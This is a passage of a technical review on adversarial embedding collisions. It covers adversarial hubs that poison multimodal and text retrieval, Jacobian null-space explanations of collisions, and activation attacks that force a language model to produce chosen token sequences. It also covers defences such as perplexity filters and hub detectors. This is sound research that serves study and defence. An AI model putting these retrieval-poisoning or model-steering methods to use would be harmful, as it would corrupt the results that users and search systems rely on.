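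However, the strings don't reproduce the query's embedding. Similarities of 0.89 and 0.65 correspond to angles of about 27 and 50 degrees, while the typical image match on ImageBind reached 0.98, or about 11 degrees. Gupta's strings only had to be closer to the query than a relevant passage was, and such a passage may not be very close, since it answers the query without restating it. A longer search might get closer. For three of the retrievers on five collections, the success rate was 59.1% after 5,000 attempted changes and 88.6% after 50,000, and the similarity kept rising after it had exceeded that of the relevant passages.

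ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps one vector per token instead of one per passage, was harder to fool. Relevant passages had higher average scores on five of the seven collections. Compressing a whole passage into a single vector may contribute to the problem, although this evidence comes from only one model that keeps a vector per token.

### Hubs

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) measures this by k-occurrence, the number of points that have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. In a single set of points, the average k-occurrence is k. The paper uses k = 10 and calls a point a hub if its k-occurrence is at least 100, ten times the average.

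High dimension makes hubs more likely because distances become nearly equal. The squared distance between two random points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 300 dimensions is a sum of 300 independent terms that average 2, so the distance is nearly always close to √600, or about 24.5. A point at the centre of the distribution is only about √300, or 17.3, from the others. It would be the nearest neighbour of practically every point, although it isn't close to any of them. Points slightly nearer the centre than usual are also closer to the others, by a smaller margin, so they tend to become hubs.

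Nielsen and colleagues call hubs that arise this way "nuisance hubs", but some hubs are useful. When a language model predicts the next token, common tokens such as "the" are hubs because they are often good guesses. On one text collection, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub, and 28% of the time when it was not.

### One image for thousands of captions

An attacker can create a hub on purpose. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) took random photographs from a collection of 5,000 and altered each one, by at most 16/255 per pixel value, to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 random captions. They then put the altered photograph back in the collection and searched with 25,000 captions.

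Later work often repeats one result from this study. For example, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that one hub came first for 84% of the test queries. In the original paper, that hub, made with ImageBind, ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions (84.5%), while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The main results, averaged over 100 hubs, were 85.1% for ImageBind, 62.0% for AudioCLIP and 97.6% for the most vulnerable version of CLIP. Under a budget of 8/255, the ImageBind hubs still came first for 62.8% of the captions.

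The 100 captions and the test captions both came from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. When Zhang and colleagues instead built hubs from descriptions of short videos, the success rate on the MS-COCO captions fell to 35.8%, and with text from a dataset of bird photographs it fell to 4.8%. So the attacker needs to know roughly what people will search for, but not the exact queries.

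Searches with an image as the query were much harder to disrupt. On a collection of 200 bird photographs, the ImageBind hub came first for only 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 87.7%. The researchers suggest that this is because ImageBind keeps images and texts in separate clusters. A photograph and its own caption have an average similarity of only 0.311, so a hub can outrank the correct photograph without being very close to the caption. When the query is also an image, the hub must outrank photographs that are closer to the query.

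### How crowding helps

Many encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so that they all point in roughly the same direction. This property is called anisotropy, and a short calculation shows how it helps a hub. Let q₁, …, q_N be the embeddings of the queries, scaled to length 1, and let c be their average. The average cosine similarity between a hub embedding p, also of length 1, and the queries is

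(1/N) Σ p · qᵢ = p · c.

An attacker who wants p to be close to many queries therefore only has to aim for their centre, c. The average similarity between p and the queries is highest when p points the same way as c, and it then equals the length of c. The square of that length is ρ, the average similarity between the queries, so the highest possible average is √ρ. If the queries point in all directions and ρ is zero, aiming for the centre gains nothing. If ρ is 0.25, a hub can reach an average of 0.5, twice the average similarity between queries.

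The measurements on ImageBind agree with this. The average similarity between two captions is 0.219, for which the formula gives 0.47 at the centre. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. Their altered photographs reached an average similarity of 0.392, still well above the 0.311 between a photograph and its caption. Dividing 0.392 by 0.454 gives a cosine similarity of about 0.86 between the altered photograph and the centre. So the photographs became hubs even though their embeddings were still about 30 degrees from the target.

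Crowding also raises the scores of correct matches, so a hub won't necessarily rank first. It has to outscore the correct result for each query, which is harder in text collections than among images retrieved by caption. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) used the same averaging objective to create text passages for nine retrievers. The passages consistently ranked first when they targeted a single query. Adding at most one passage per million in the collection was enough to appear in the top results for most queries about one subject, such as a public figure. Covering unrelated queries on many subjects was possible but took many more passages.

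Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that, among nine retrievers, those with more crowded embeddings tended to be more vulnerable. This is a correlation, and the retrievers also differ in other ways. For example, those that compare embeddings by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, measured crowding in five text encoders. They grouped queries by topic and measured the cosine similarity between each topic's average embedding and the overall average. The mean similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 across the encoders. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual queries, so these figures make the embeddings look more crowded than they are. Still, they suggest that a text near the centre of one topic will often be fairly close to other topics.

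In the same study, Pathak and Sharma first optimised hub vectors directly in the embedding space, without any text behind them, and then searched for 32-token texts with the same embeddings. The discrete search didn't fully reproduce the vectors, and the best texts had an average similarity of 0.864 to them. The search ran for only 120 steps, so a longer one might have found closer matches.

### What hubs say about prevalence

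A hub is one input whose embedding is close to many queries. The existence of hubs is separate from the previous section's claim that almost every photograph has a slightly altered copy that matches an unrelated target, and neither implies the other. A hub might have no such copy, and every photograph could have one even if the encoder had no hubs.

The image hubs offer some evidence about adversarial neighbours, because Zhang and colleagues started from random photographs and kept their changes within a fixed budget. On ImageBind, the success rates of the 100 hubs had a standard deviation of only 3.1 percentage points, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a lucky starting image. But the target was always the centre of a set of captions, and the embeddings of the altered photographs came close to it but didn't match it.

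Gupta's experiment provides better evidence about targets because it used 1,792 queries and counted the failures. However, it always started from the same filler string and did not limit how many characters could change. None of these text studies shows that a small change to an ordinary sentence can give it the embedding of an unrelated sentence.

### Filters and hub detectors

Meaningless text is easy to detect because it has low probability under a language model. Song and colleagues estimate that a filter could catch 90% of their basic collisions while discarding at most about 5% of real texts. They also made more fluent collisions by rewarding probable wording. These still ranked first in 86% of conversations, but lifted only 12% of the irrelevant articles into the top ten. To catch 90% of the fluent collisions, the filter would have to discard between 14% and 95% of real texts, depending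 on the task.

Hubs are conspicuous in a different way, because they appear in the results of so many searches. One defence keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that matches too many of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageBind, a general hub went from ranking first for 85.1% of captions to ranking first for none. Hubs aimed at one cluster of related captions rarely match the queries in the bank, so they still ranked first for 95.3% of those captions, down from 100%.

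Habler and colleagues built a scanner that looks for hubs in an existing collection. It found 90% of the planted hubs when allowed to flag 0.2% of all items, and all of them when allowed to flag 0.4%. Scanning each subject area separately caught all the targeted hubs that a scan of the whole collection had missed.

Pathak and Sharma check each document before it enters the collection by counting how many of 5,571 test queries would return it. On their main encoder, this caught 92% to 100% of the effective hubs they had optimised directly as vectors, depending on the attack settings, and an average of 91% of those made from real text. Checking each topic separately did not improve the results on any of the five encoders. They attribute this to crowding, since a hub for one topic also appears in searches on others. That explanation may not apply to image search. Zhang and colleagues made image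 hubs that each targeted a single word. These hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing the word, but reached the top ten for only 0.7% of all captions.

The check also flagged 86% of the strongest natural hubs, which were legitimate documents. Because it only counts searches, it can't distinguish a document built to be a hub from one that became a hub by chance. Pathak and Sharma propose using information about each document's source to tell them apart.

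## Directions an encoder ignores and directions it amplifies

Salman and colleagues offer an explanation from linear algebra for why an encoder has so many matching images so close to ordinary photographs. They argue that, near any one image, the encoder behaves much like a matrix. Most changes to the image don't affect the matrix's output, so very different images can share an embedding. A few changes affect the output strongly, so a faint perturbation can move an embedding a long way.

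### The encoder as a matrix near one image

If d is a small change to an input x, the embedding changes by roughly the Jacobian times d:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d.

ImageBind's Jacobian J has 1,024 rows, so its rank is at most 1,024. Pixel space has 150,528 dimensions, so the null space, which contains the directions d for which J d = 0, has at least 149,504. Moving an image in these directions doesn't change its embedding to first order. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the normal space, which has less than 0.7% of the dimensions of pixel space.

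The singular value decomposition sorts the normal space by strength. It writes the Jacobian as a sum,

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sₙuₙvₙᵀ,

in which each vᵢ (a right singular vector) is a direction in pixel space, each uᵢ is a direction in embedding space, and the singular value sᵢ is a stretch factor. A small step of length t along vᵢ moves the embedding by sᵢt along uᵢ and in no other direction. The vᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The 154 million derivatives therefore reduce to at most 1,024 separate channels, each with its own gain.

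Salman and colleagues computed the decomposition for ImageBind and found that several singular values are much larger than the rest. They attribute this to the training data and training algorithm. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing encoders trained in different ways.

### Sensitivity measured direction by direction

Researchers often blame adversarial examples on a large Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. In a very small region, this is about equal to the largest singular value. It describes only the most sensitive direction, so Salman and colleagues also measured sensitivity along individual directions. For a direction d of length 1, their local directional Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

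‖f(x + βd) − f(x + αd)‖ ≤ L |β − α|

whenever α and β stay within a short range around zero.

The measured constants agreed well with the singular values along the right singular vectors of one photograph, so the matrix described the encoder well over that range. The constants were consistently small along 10,000 random directions in the null space. Random directions in all of pixel space gave much larger constants, because about 8% of such a direction's length typically lies in the normal space. The matching search's directions gave the largest constants, about 100 times those for random directions and 10,000 times those for null directions.

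The search finds sensitive directions because its gradient, with r as the remaining difference between the embeddings, is

Jᵀr = s₁(u₁·r)v₁ + s₂(u₂·r)v₂ + … + sₙ(uₙ·r)vₙ,

so each direction counts in proportion to its singular value.

The gap between search directions and random ones also gives a rough estimate of the number of strong directions. If k singular values were equal and the rest were zero, the encoder would stretch a change along any strong direction √(150,528/k) times as much as a change along a typical random direction. That factor is 12 when k is 1,024 and 388 when k is 1. A factor of 100 means k is about 15. The gap of "two orders of magnitude" is a round figure, so there could be a handful of strong directions or several dozen, but probably far fewer than 1,024.

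### The cost of a match

A few strong directions let a small perturbation move the embedding far, but a match requires one specific move, D = f(x_t) − f(x). The decomposition gives its cost. Let cᵢ = uᵢ·D be the component of D along the output direction uᵢ. Only vᵢ moves the embedding along uᵢ, so the perturbation must contain a step of length cᵢ/sᵢ along vᵢ. These steps are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Any extra step in the null space makes the perturbation longer without helping. The smallest perturbation that produces D, to first order, therefore satisfies

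‖d‖² = (c₁/s₁)² + (c₂/s₂)² + … + (cₙ/sₙ)².

If D has a component along an output direction whose singular value is zero, no perturbation achieves the match to first order.

The encoder f(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) has three inputs, two outputs, and singular values of 10 and 0.1. Moving the embedding by 1 along the first output requires an input change of 0.1, and moving it by 1 along the second requires an input change of 10. The third input has no effect on the embedding. A move of length 1 halfway between the two outputs requires an input change of 7.07, nearly all of it in x₂. The Lipschitz constant of 10 implies only that a move of length 1 requires an input change of at least 0.1.

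A null space alone therefore doesn't make small attacks possible. Changing the third input produces endless collisions, but it can't bring the embedding closer to a target. An encoder that outputs only the average of an image's 150,528 pixel values has a null space of 150,527 dimensions, yet raising the average by 0.1 requires a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at least 38.8. The smallest such perturbation brightens every pixel value by 0.1, which anyone would notice. Conversely, the one-input encoder f(x) = 10x has no null space and is still sensitive.

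The formula also shows that an approximate match can require a much smaller input change than an exact one. In the example with three inputs, suppose the embedding must move by (1, 0.1). Producing the whole move takes an input change of size about 1.0. Producing only the first component takes a change of size 0.1 and leaves a difference of 0.1 in the embedding. The typical ImageBind match left a difference of about a fifth of the embedding's length. If that difference lies mostly along weak directions, an exact match might need a considerably larger change to the image.

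Plain gradient descent also removes the components with large singular values first. Each step multiplies the remaining difference along uᵢ by 1 − ηsᵢ², where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the search removes the first component of the example in a single step but takes about 7,000 steps to halve the second. A learning rate above 0.02 would make the first component grow. Uneven singular values may partly explain why the ImageBind searches took thousands of steps.

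To test whether the linear explanation accounts for the faint changes that the searches found, a researcher could use the formula to predict the perturbation length for many pairs of images and compare the predictions with the actual lengths. The singular values alone aren't enough to predict the length, because it also depends on how much of each required move lies along the weak directions.

### Exact null spaces in the first layer

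The null space of the Jacobian generally differs from image to image. Some vision transformers also have a null space that is exact and the same for every image, as Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, point out. The first layer multiplies the numbers in each image patch by the same matrix. If a patch has more numbers than the matrix puts out, some changes to the patch must disappear. Liu and colleagues computed the dimension of this null space for several pre-trained models, including these:

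| Model | Patch size in pixels | Numbers in per patch | Numbers out per patch | Null-space dimension per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

A 224-by-224 image has 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so for that version of ViT-base the null space of the whole image has 112,896 dimensions. Adding any pattern from this space to any image leaves the output unchanged, however visible the pattern is. Liu and colleagues show an example in which obvious noise covers the picture but the model makes the same prediction as it does without the noise. They suggest using such patterns as watermarks.

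However, this can't be the general explanation for collisions, because the null space is tiny or absent in several common models. ImageBind's encoder turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which contains 588 numbers, into 1,280 numbers, so this step need not discard any information. Its null space must come mainly from later layers, which condense all the patches into a single embedding.

Those later layers are nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues searched numerically for noise that has little effect on their output. They added the same noise vector to every image's activations after the patch layer. They optimised the vector on about 9,500 Imagenette pictures and tested it on about 4,000 others, where it changed few of the model's predictions. When they shuffled its entries, which keeps its length but changes its direction, it did much more damage.

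A true null space contains every multiple and every sum of its vectors. The noise vectors had this property only within a limited range. Shrinking one or blending two kept the effect small. Liu and colleagues also measured the effect by the classifier's output, so the embedding may have moved in directions that don't change that output.

### Weak directions inside the network

Later studies use the singular vectors of other matrices in the network. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu showed in 2025 that targeted perturbations can be written as combinations of the right singular vectors of the Jacobian from the image to a classifier's label scores, according to *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026). Part of this follows from the algebra, since every gradient step is such a combination. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, each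 plain gradient step lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, though that space changes with the image.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues examine the weight matrices of individual layers, and their result at first seems to contradict the amplification account. They attacked three models that answer questions about images (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5), aiming only to spoil the image description. Even an attack that only pushed the internal vectors away from their original values tended to turn them towards the directions that certain layers shrink most, while their alignment with the most amplified directions stayed the same or fell. This pattern appeared in the feed-forward layers but not the attention layers.

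The researchers then built an attack that directly rewards this alignment. In tests on 100 ImageNet images per setting, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 to 0.005, it did more damage than six existing attacks. On one measure of change in the description's meaning, its advantage over the strongest of them was 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL, at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% on Gemma 3. Steering the vectors towards the most amplified directions instead did only minor damage on Qwen2.5-VL.

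The two accounts are compatible because an altered vector can lie along a weak direction even when the change that produced it has a large component along a strong one. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1. An internal vector of (1, 0) gives an output of (10, 0). If an attack turns the vector to (0, 1), the layer's weakest direction, the output becomes (0, 0.1). The attack changed the vector by (−1, 1), and nearly all of the effect on the output comes from removing the component that the layer amplifies.

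The attack also works because it only has to destroy information. A perturbation meant to match a chosen embedding has to carry specific new information through the network, and a layer that shrinks the vector would weaken that information too. This study therefore provides little evidence about embedding matching.

The counts reported by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues don't support their further suggestion that Qwen2.5-VL was affected most because it has the highest proportion of near-null directions. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 24.9% of the matrices they checked in Qwen2.5-VL, but in 27.7% of those in LLaVA-1.5. Gemma 3, the least affected model, does have the lowest share, at 12.2%, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

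### When a second encoder sets the budget

Pixel norms don't apply to text, so *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures the size of a change by its effect on a second encoder, called the proxy. The encoder under attack is called the target. The attacker wants a paraphrase whose embedding stays close to the original's in the proxy but moves far from it in the target.

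Since text isn't continuous, they describe paraphrases near a sentence by a set of continuous coordinates u. Each encoder then has a Jacobian with respect to u, J_M for the target and J_P for the proxy. To first order, the attacker's problem is to make ‖J_M u‖ as large as possible while keeping ‖J_P u‖ ≤ η, where η is the budget. The answer depends on the matrices A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P. The best directions satisfy

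A u = λ B u

for the largest possible λ, called the top generalised eigenvalue, and they move the target's embedding by η√λ. If the proxy simply measured the length of u, B would be the identity matrix and √λ would be the largest singular value of J_M.

The attacker's best direction is therefore the one that the target amplifies most relative to the proxy. Suppose the target stretches two directions by factors of 2 and 1, and the proxy stretches them by 2 and 0.1. The target is more sensitive to the first direction, but a perturbation in the second moves the target's output ten times as far for the same budget, as measured by the proxy.

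A null space in the proxy can make attacks possible here. If the target responds to a direction that the proxy ignores, the attacker can move the target's embedding while the proxy's stays fixed to first order, and λ is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume in their proofs that the proxy responds to every direction they consider, and in their calculations they add a small amount to B to ensure this.

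Their theory also shows why flipping a label is easier than matching an embedding. A linear classifier on top of the target responds to only one direction w in the embedding space, which we can take to have length 1. If the embedding lies at a distance γ from the decision boundary, the smallest budget that flips the label is, to first order,

γ / √(wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w).

The components of the embedding perpendicular to w can take any value. In the earlier encoder with singular values of 10 and 0.1, suppose w points halfway between the two output directions and the boundary is at a distance of 1. The smallest input change that reaches the boundary has an ordinary length of 0.14. Moving the embedding by 1 along w, with no sideways movement, requires an input change of length 7.07, fifty times as long.

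Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, with a version of Sentence-BERT as the proxy. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. They chose the coordinates u in two ways: by mixing small amounts of other tokens into the sentence, and by combining the embedding changes of real paraphrases, typically about 35 per sentence. The most effective direction moved the embedding a median of about 11 times as far as any direction could move it along w with mixed tokens, and about 5 times as far with paraphrases, so most of the worst-case movement did not affect the classifier's output.

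The linear model was accurate only for very small changes. With mixed tokens, the predicted and actual movements agreed up to a budget of about 0.03, and beyond that the actual movement was smaller than predicted. Every generated paraphrase needed a budget of at least about 0.25. The linear model based on paraphrases predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped at the largest budgets, but trying every available paraphrase flipped only about 39%. Part of this gap reflects the short list of paraphrases, since each increase in its length had flipped more sentences (4 candidates flipped 11% and 25 flipped 31%). The paper attributes the rest to the linear model, which overstates the number of flips.

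### Where the linear approximation breaks down

A network made only of fixed linear layers and ReLUs divides its input space into regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the encoder is exactly linear. Salman and colleagues also describe vision transformers as piecewise linear, but acknowledge that softmax makes this only approximate.

Softmax turns similarity scores between patches into attention weights. The network multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the image, and a product of two changing quantities isn't linear. Layer normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides each vector by its own spread. Standard vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they don't have sharp boundaries between linear regions. The linear formula is therefore an approximation everywhere, with an error that grows roughly with the square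 of the change. It is useful if this error stays small over the length of a typical perturbation.

The match between singular values and measured constants is evidence that the error is small very close to the image. But in their Imagenette study, Salman and colleagues computed an image's singular values before and after matching it to a photograph of a tench, and the two sets were very different. So the Jacobian at the starting image doesn't describe the whole search, and the formula evaluated there gives only an estimate.

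The same study derives a prediction about random noise, which can be checked against its own results. If the encoder is linear and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value, the embedding follows a normal distribution around its original position, with covariance σ²JJᵀ. ImageBind prefers label 0 to label 1 when f(x)·(t₀ − t₁) is positive, where t₀ and t₁ are the embeddings of the two label sentences. Under noise, this quantity is also normally distributed. Its mean stays the same, and its variance is

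σ² (t₀ − t₁)ᵀ JJᵀ (t₀ − t₁).

The linear model therefore predicts that a label that leads before noise is added will still lead in more than half of the noisy copies, however strong the noise is. Unaltered photographs did keep their labels, but most altered ones returned to their true class under noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, whereas the model predicts that fewer than half would. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that strength has an ℓ2 length of about 11.6, at least six times that of a typical matching perturbation. The linear approximation around an altered image must fail somewhere within that distance.

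Curvature can also appear very close to an unaltered image. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (AAAI 2024) tracked the output of the last layer before the classifier while the input moved in a straight line. The output moved in a nearly straight line in convolutional networks, but followed a curved path for some images in transformers such as Swin. A small jump away from the starting image reached a region where the output moved straight towards the decision boundary. For such images, the Jacobian at the starting point can make the encoder look more robust than it is.

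### From nearby collisions to distant ones

The null space explains collisions only between images that are close together. If the Jacobian has its full rank of 1,024 at an image, then by a standard theorem of calculus, the nearby inputs with the same embedding form a smooth surface of 149,504 dimensions. But those inputs may all look like the same photograph, whereas the church and the boy holding a fish, which also collide, are much farther apart.

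To travel that far, one has to follow the surface. Each step along the null space changes the embedding slightly because the surface curves, so one adjusts the input to restore the embedding, then recomputes the null space at the new position. One can't tell from the local calculation where this path leads. For the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², a path of constant output that starts at (1, 0) stays on a circle and never gets more than 2 away from its start. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same output, but every path between them passes through inputs with a different output.

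In one example, Salman and colleagues used the matching search to join local null spaces into a longer path. Their other collisions come from separate searches, which don't establish that a path of constant embedding connects the images. The count of 149,504 dimensions doesn't establish this either, because it describes the surface at a single point. A surface with that many dimensions could still lie entirely within an imperceptible distance of the photograph.

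## Mapping many input dimensions to few output dimensions

ImageBind's null space is so large because the encoder turns 150,528 input numbers into 1,024 output numbers. Some researchers think this mismatch is the cause of adversarial examples. In their view, an attacker can adjust so many input numbers, and has so few output numbers to set, that a small change to the input is usually enough. This would explain why such different networks share the weakness, since most classifiers and encoders output far fewer numbers than they take in.

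### The cost of a match under a random projection

The simplest encoder with this mismatch is a random projection, which multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. It is untrained, so only its dimensions could make it vulnerable. The arithmetic below is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose an attacker wants to give an image x the embedding of another image x_t. Adding the whole difference x_t − x would work, but most of that difference lies in the null space and doesn't affect the embedding. The attacker only needs the part in the normal space. Because the rows are random, the normal space contains on average n/m of the squared length of any difference, so the smallest matching change δ has length

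‖δ‖ ≈ √(n/m) ‖x_t − x‖.

The square root of 1,024/150,528 is 0.082, so matching the target's embedding requires a change about 8% as large as the distance between the two images. If the images differ by 0.3 per pixel value (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), the change is about 0.025 per pixel value, or 6/255. It moves the image less than 1% of the way towards the target, and the rest of the change looks like noise. A person might notice a faint grain in smooth areas but would still see the original picture.

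How much an image must change depends heavily on its size. A 32-by-32 colour image has only 3,072 numbers, so matching 1,024 outputs would require a change of 58% of the distance, or 44/255 per pixel value, which anyone would see.

The changes that produced the ImageBind matches were much smaller than this calculation predicts. The predicted change of 6/255 per pixel value has an ℓ2 length of 9.6, five to seven times the 1.4 to 1.9 implied by ImageBind's PSNR figures. The retinal experiments don't fit the calculation well either. Going from 442,368 numbers to 384 should mean that a match requires a change of only 3% of the distance, yet those embeddings ended up further from their targets than ImageBind's. This comparison is rough, because the retinal searches had a fixed budget and matched only one of the model's two embeddings.

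Large singular values can't explain ImageBind's extra sensitivity on their own. In a linear encoder, a large singular value amplifies the difference between the two photographs as much as it amplifies the attacker's change, so it cancels out of the minimum-perturbation formula. A large singular value only helps the attacker if the encoder is steep near the photograph and flatter further away. For example, tanh(10x) rises from 0 to almost 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but an attacker who starts at x = 0 is already 90% of the way to the target's output at x = 0.147.

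### Encoders that read what differs most

A small perturbation is enough to attack the random projection because the projection discards 99.3% of the squared difference between two images. For any linear encoder, the smallest perturbation that makes one image's embedding match another's is √p times the distance between the images, where p is the share of their squared difference that lies in the normal space. The number of outputs alone doesn't determine p.

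An encoder that shrinks each image to a thumbnail takes a much larger change to fool than a random projection with the same number of outputs. The encoder divides a 224-by-224 picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and outputs each block's average colour, which makes 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. With a random projection to 588 numbers, an attacker could match a target's output by changing the image by 6% of the distance between the two, or about 5/255 for images that differ by 0.3. To match the target's thumbnail, the attacker has to add the difference between the two averages to every pixel in each block. If the thumbnails differ by 0.2, the smallest change is 0.2 per pixel value, or 51/255, and the altered picture would look like the target from across a room.

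Both encoders have the same mismatch between input and output dimensions, but matching another image's output takes a much more visible change with the thumbnail encoder. This is because photographs differ a great deal in their broad areas of light and dark, which the thumbnail records. If an encoder recorded the 1,024 directions in which natural images differ most, and these held 90% of the squared difference between two images, a match would require a change 95% as large as the distance between them. A mismatch of dimensions therefore makes small matching changes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

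### Badger's topological argument

Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, makes a stronger claim, that the mismatch forces a network to be nearly discontinuous. The argument concerns classifiers but applies equally to encoders. It runs as follows:

1. A trained network gives different inputs different outputs.
2. It can also produce every output within its range.
3. It therefore behaves approximately like a bijection, a map that pairs each input with exactly one output and leaves none over.
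4. No continuous bijection exists between spaces of different dimension, so the network must approximate a discontinuous function. Adversarial examples are the places where its output almost jumps.

To test the claim about different outputs, Badger computed the smallest distance between the outputs for any two images in each of four standard collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it was never zero.

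The claim that the network can produce every output rests on its being a chain of continuous, unbounded functions, which isn't sufficient because ReLU is continuous and unbounded but never outputs a negative number. Later work by Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, gives better support. It studies whether the building blocks of modern networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. If each block is surjective, so is the whole chain. The property can't hold for every setting of the weights, since an attention layer with all its value weights at zero outputs only zeros. But according to *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), Jiang and Haghtalab show that it almost always holds.

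The mathematical fact about bijections is a form of the invariance of dimension. For example, a continuous function from the plane to the line assigns a number to each point on any circle in the plane. The number is highest at one point on the circle and lowest at another. Two arcs connect these points, and the function takes every value in between on both arcs, so it takes the same value at two different points. Any continuous map from a higher dimension to a lower one also gives the same output for at least two different points, whether or not it produces every possible output.

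Badger also states, incorrectly, that a bijection from the plane to the line must be discontinuous at every point. The theorem only shows that it must be discontinuous somewhere. One can make a bijection that is continuous at any chosen point by pairing the points of ever smaller rings around that point with those of ever smaller intervals around its image.

### Why a projection escapes the argument

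The argument fails because it extends a finding about the data to the whole input space. Badger's measurements show that a network keeps a finite set of images distinct, but the theorem concerns maps that keep all points distinct, including the infinitely many that appear in no dataset. A finite set has dimension zero, so the theorem does not rule out mapping it continuously to fewer dimensions while keeping its points distinct. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ keeps any finite dataset distinct unless two of its points share a first coordinate, and it has no jumps, since its output never changes by more than its input does.

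A random projection from 150,528 dimensions to 1,024 does even better. With suitable scaling, it preserves the distance between two typical images to within about 2%. It is also continuous, yet it would count as approximately discontinuous under Badger's reasoning.

The theorem does establish that if a continuous encoder has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions, every region of pixel space, however small, contains different inputs with exactly the same embedding. Like the null space, these collisions don't make small attacks possible on their own.

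Reducing the number of dimensions can make an encoder more sensitive, though this effect is much weaker than a discontinuity. A random change spreads over all m input directions, but only n of them affect the output of a linear encoder. If the encoder preserves the length of random changes on average, it must therefore stretch those n directions by a root-mean-square factor of √(m/n), which is about 12 for the random projection. The thumbnail encoder doesn't need this stretching, because it preserves much of the difference between photographs without preserving random noise.

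Badger also ran experiments, which mainly measured an expansion ratio, the change in output after a small step along the sign of the loss gradient divided by the change after an equally small random step. In discontinuous networks, the ratio grew as the steps shrank. In autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, the effect was larger when the narrowest layer was smaller relative to the input. This fits the dimensional view, but a large ratio alone doesn't indicate a near-jump, because a random projection would have a ratio of about 10 at every step size.

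The image generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that trains one network to fool another, showed strong growth in the ratio after training but very little before. Training doesn't change a network's dimensions, so the dimensions can't be the whole cause. Badger attributes this result to the way GANs are trained.

### Controlling a language model through its activations

A direct test of the dimensional view would vary the number of input and output dimensions independently. Image classifiers allow little variation in the output, because even a choice among 1,000 labels amounts to only about 10 bits. With a language model, the attacker can target a continuation of any length, and each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 adds nearly 16 bits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), the conference version of the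 2023 activation study, uses this setting.

Fort gave each model a context of random tokens and added a perturbation to the vectors of the first few, immediately after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. An optimiser then adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps so that the model would continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. The score was the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly, given the correct tokens before them. The results follow the approximate law

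t = κ f a / n,

where t is the target length at which the score falls to one half, a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of each vector that may change. Here n is the number of different contexts, each with its own target, for which the same perturbation has to work. The constant κ depends on the model.

On the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, controlling one, two, four and eight token vectors gave target lengths t of 124, 262, 511 and 910. When one perturbation had to work for two, four or eight contexts at once, t fell to 71, 34 and 17. Since t is the length at which the score is one half, an attacker could dictate only shorter texts without errors.

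To compare models, Fort converted κ into bits. A vector of d numbers with 16 bits each contains 16d bits, and the κ tokens it controls contain κ log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of input bits per controlled output bit, which Fort calls the attack resistance:

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Tokens controlled per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
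|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
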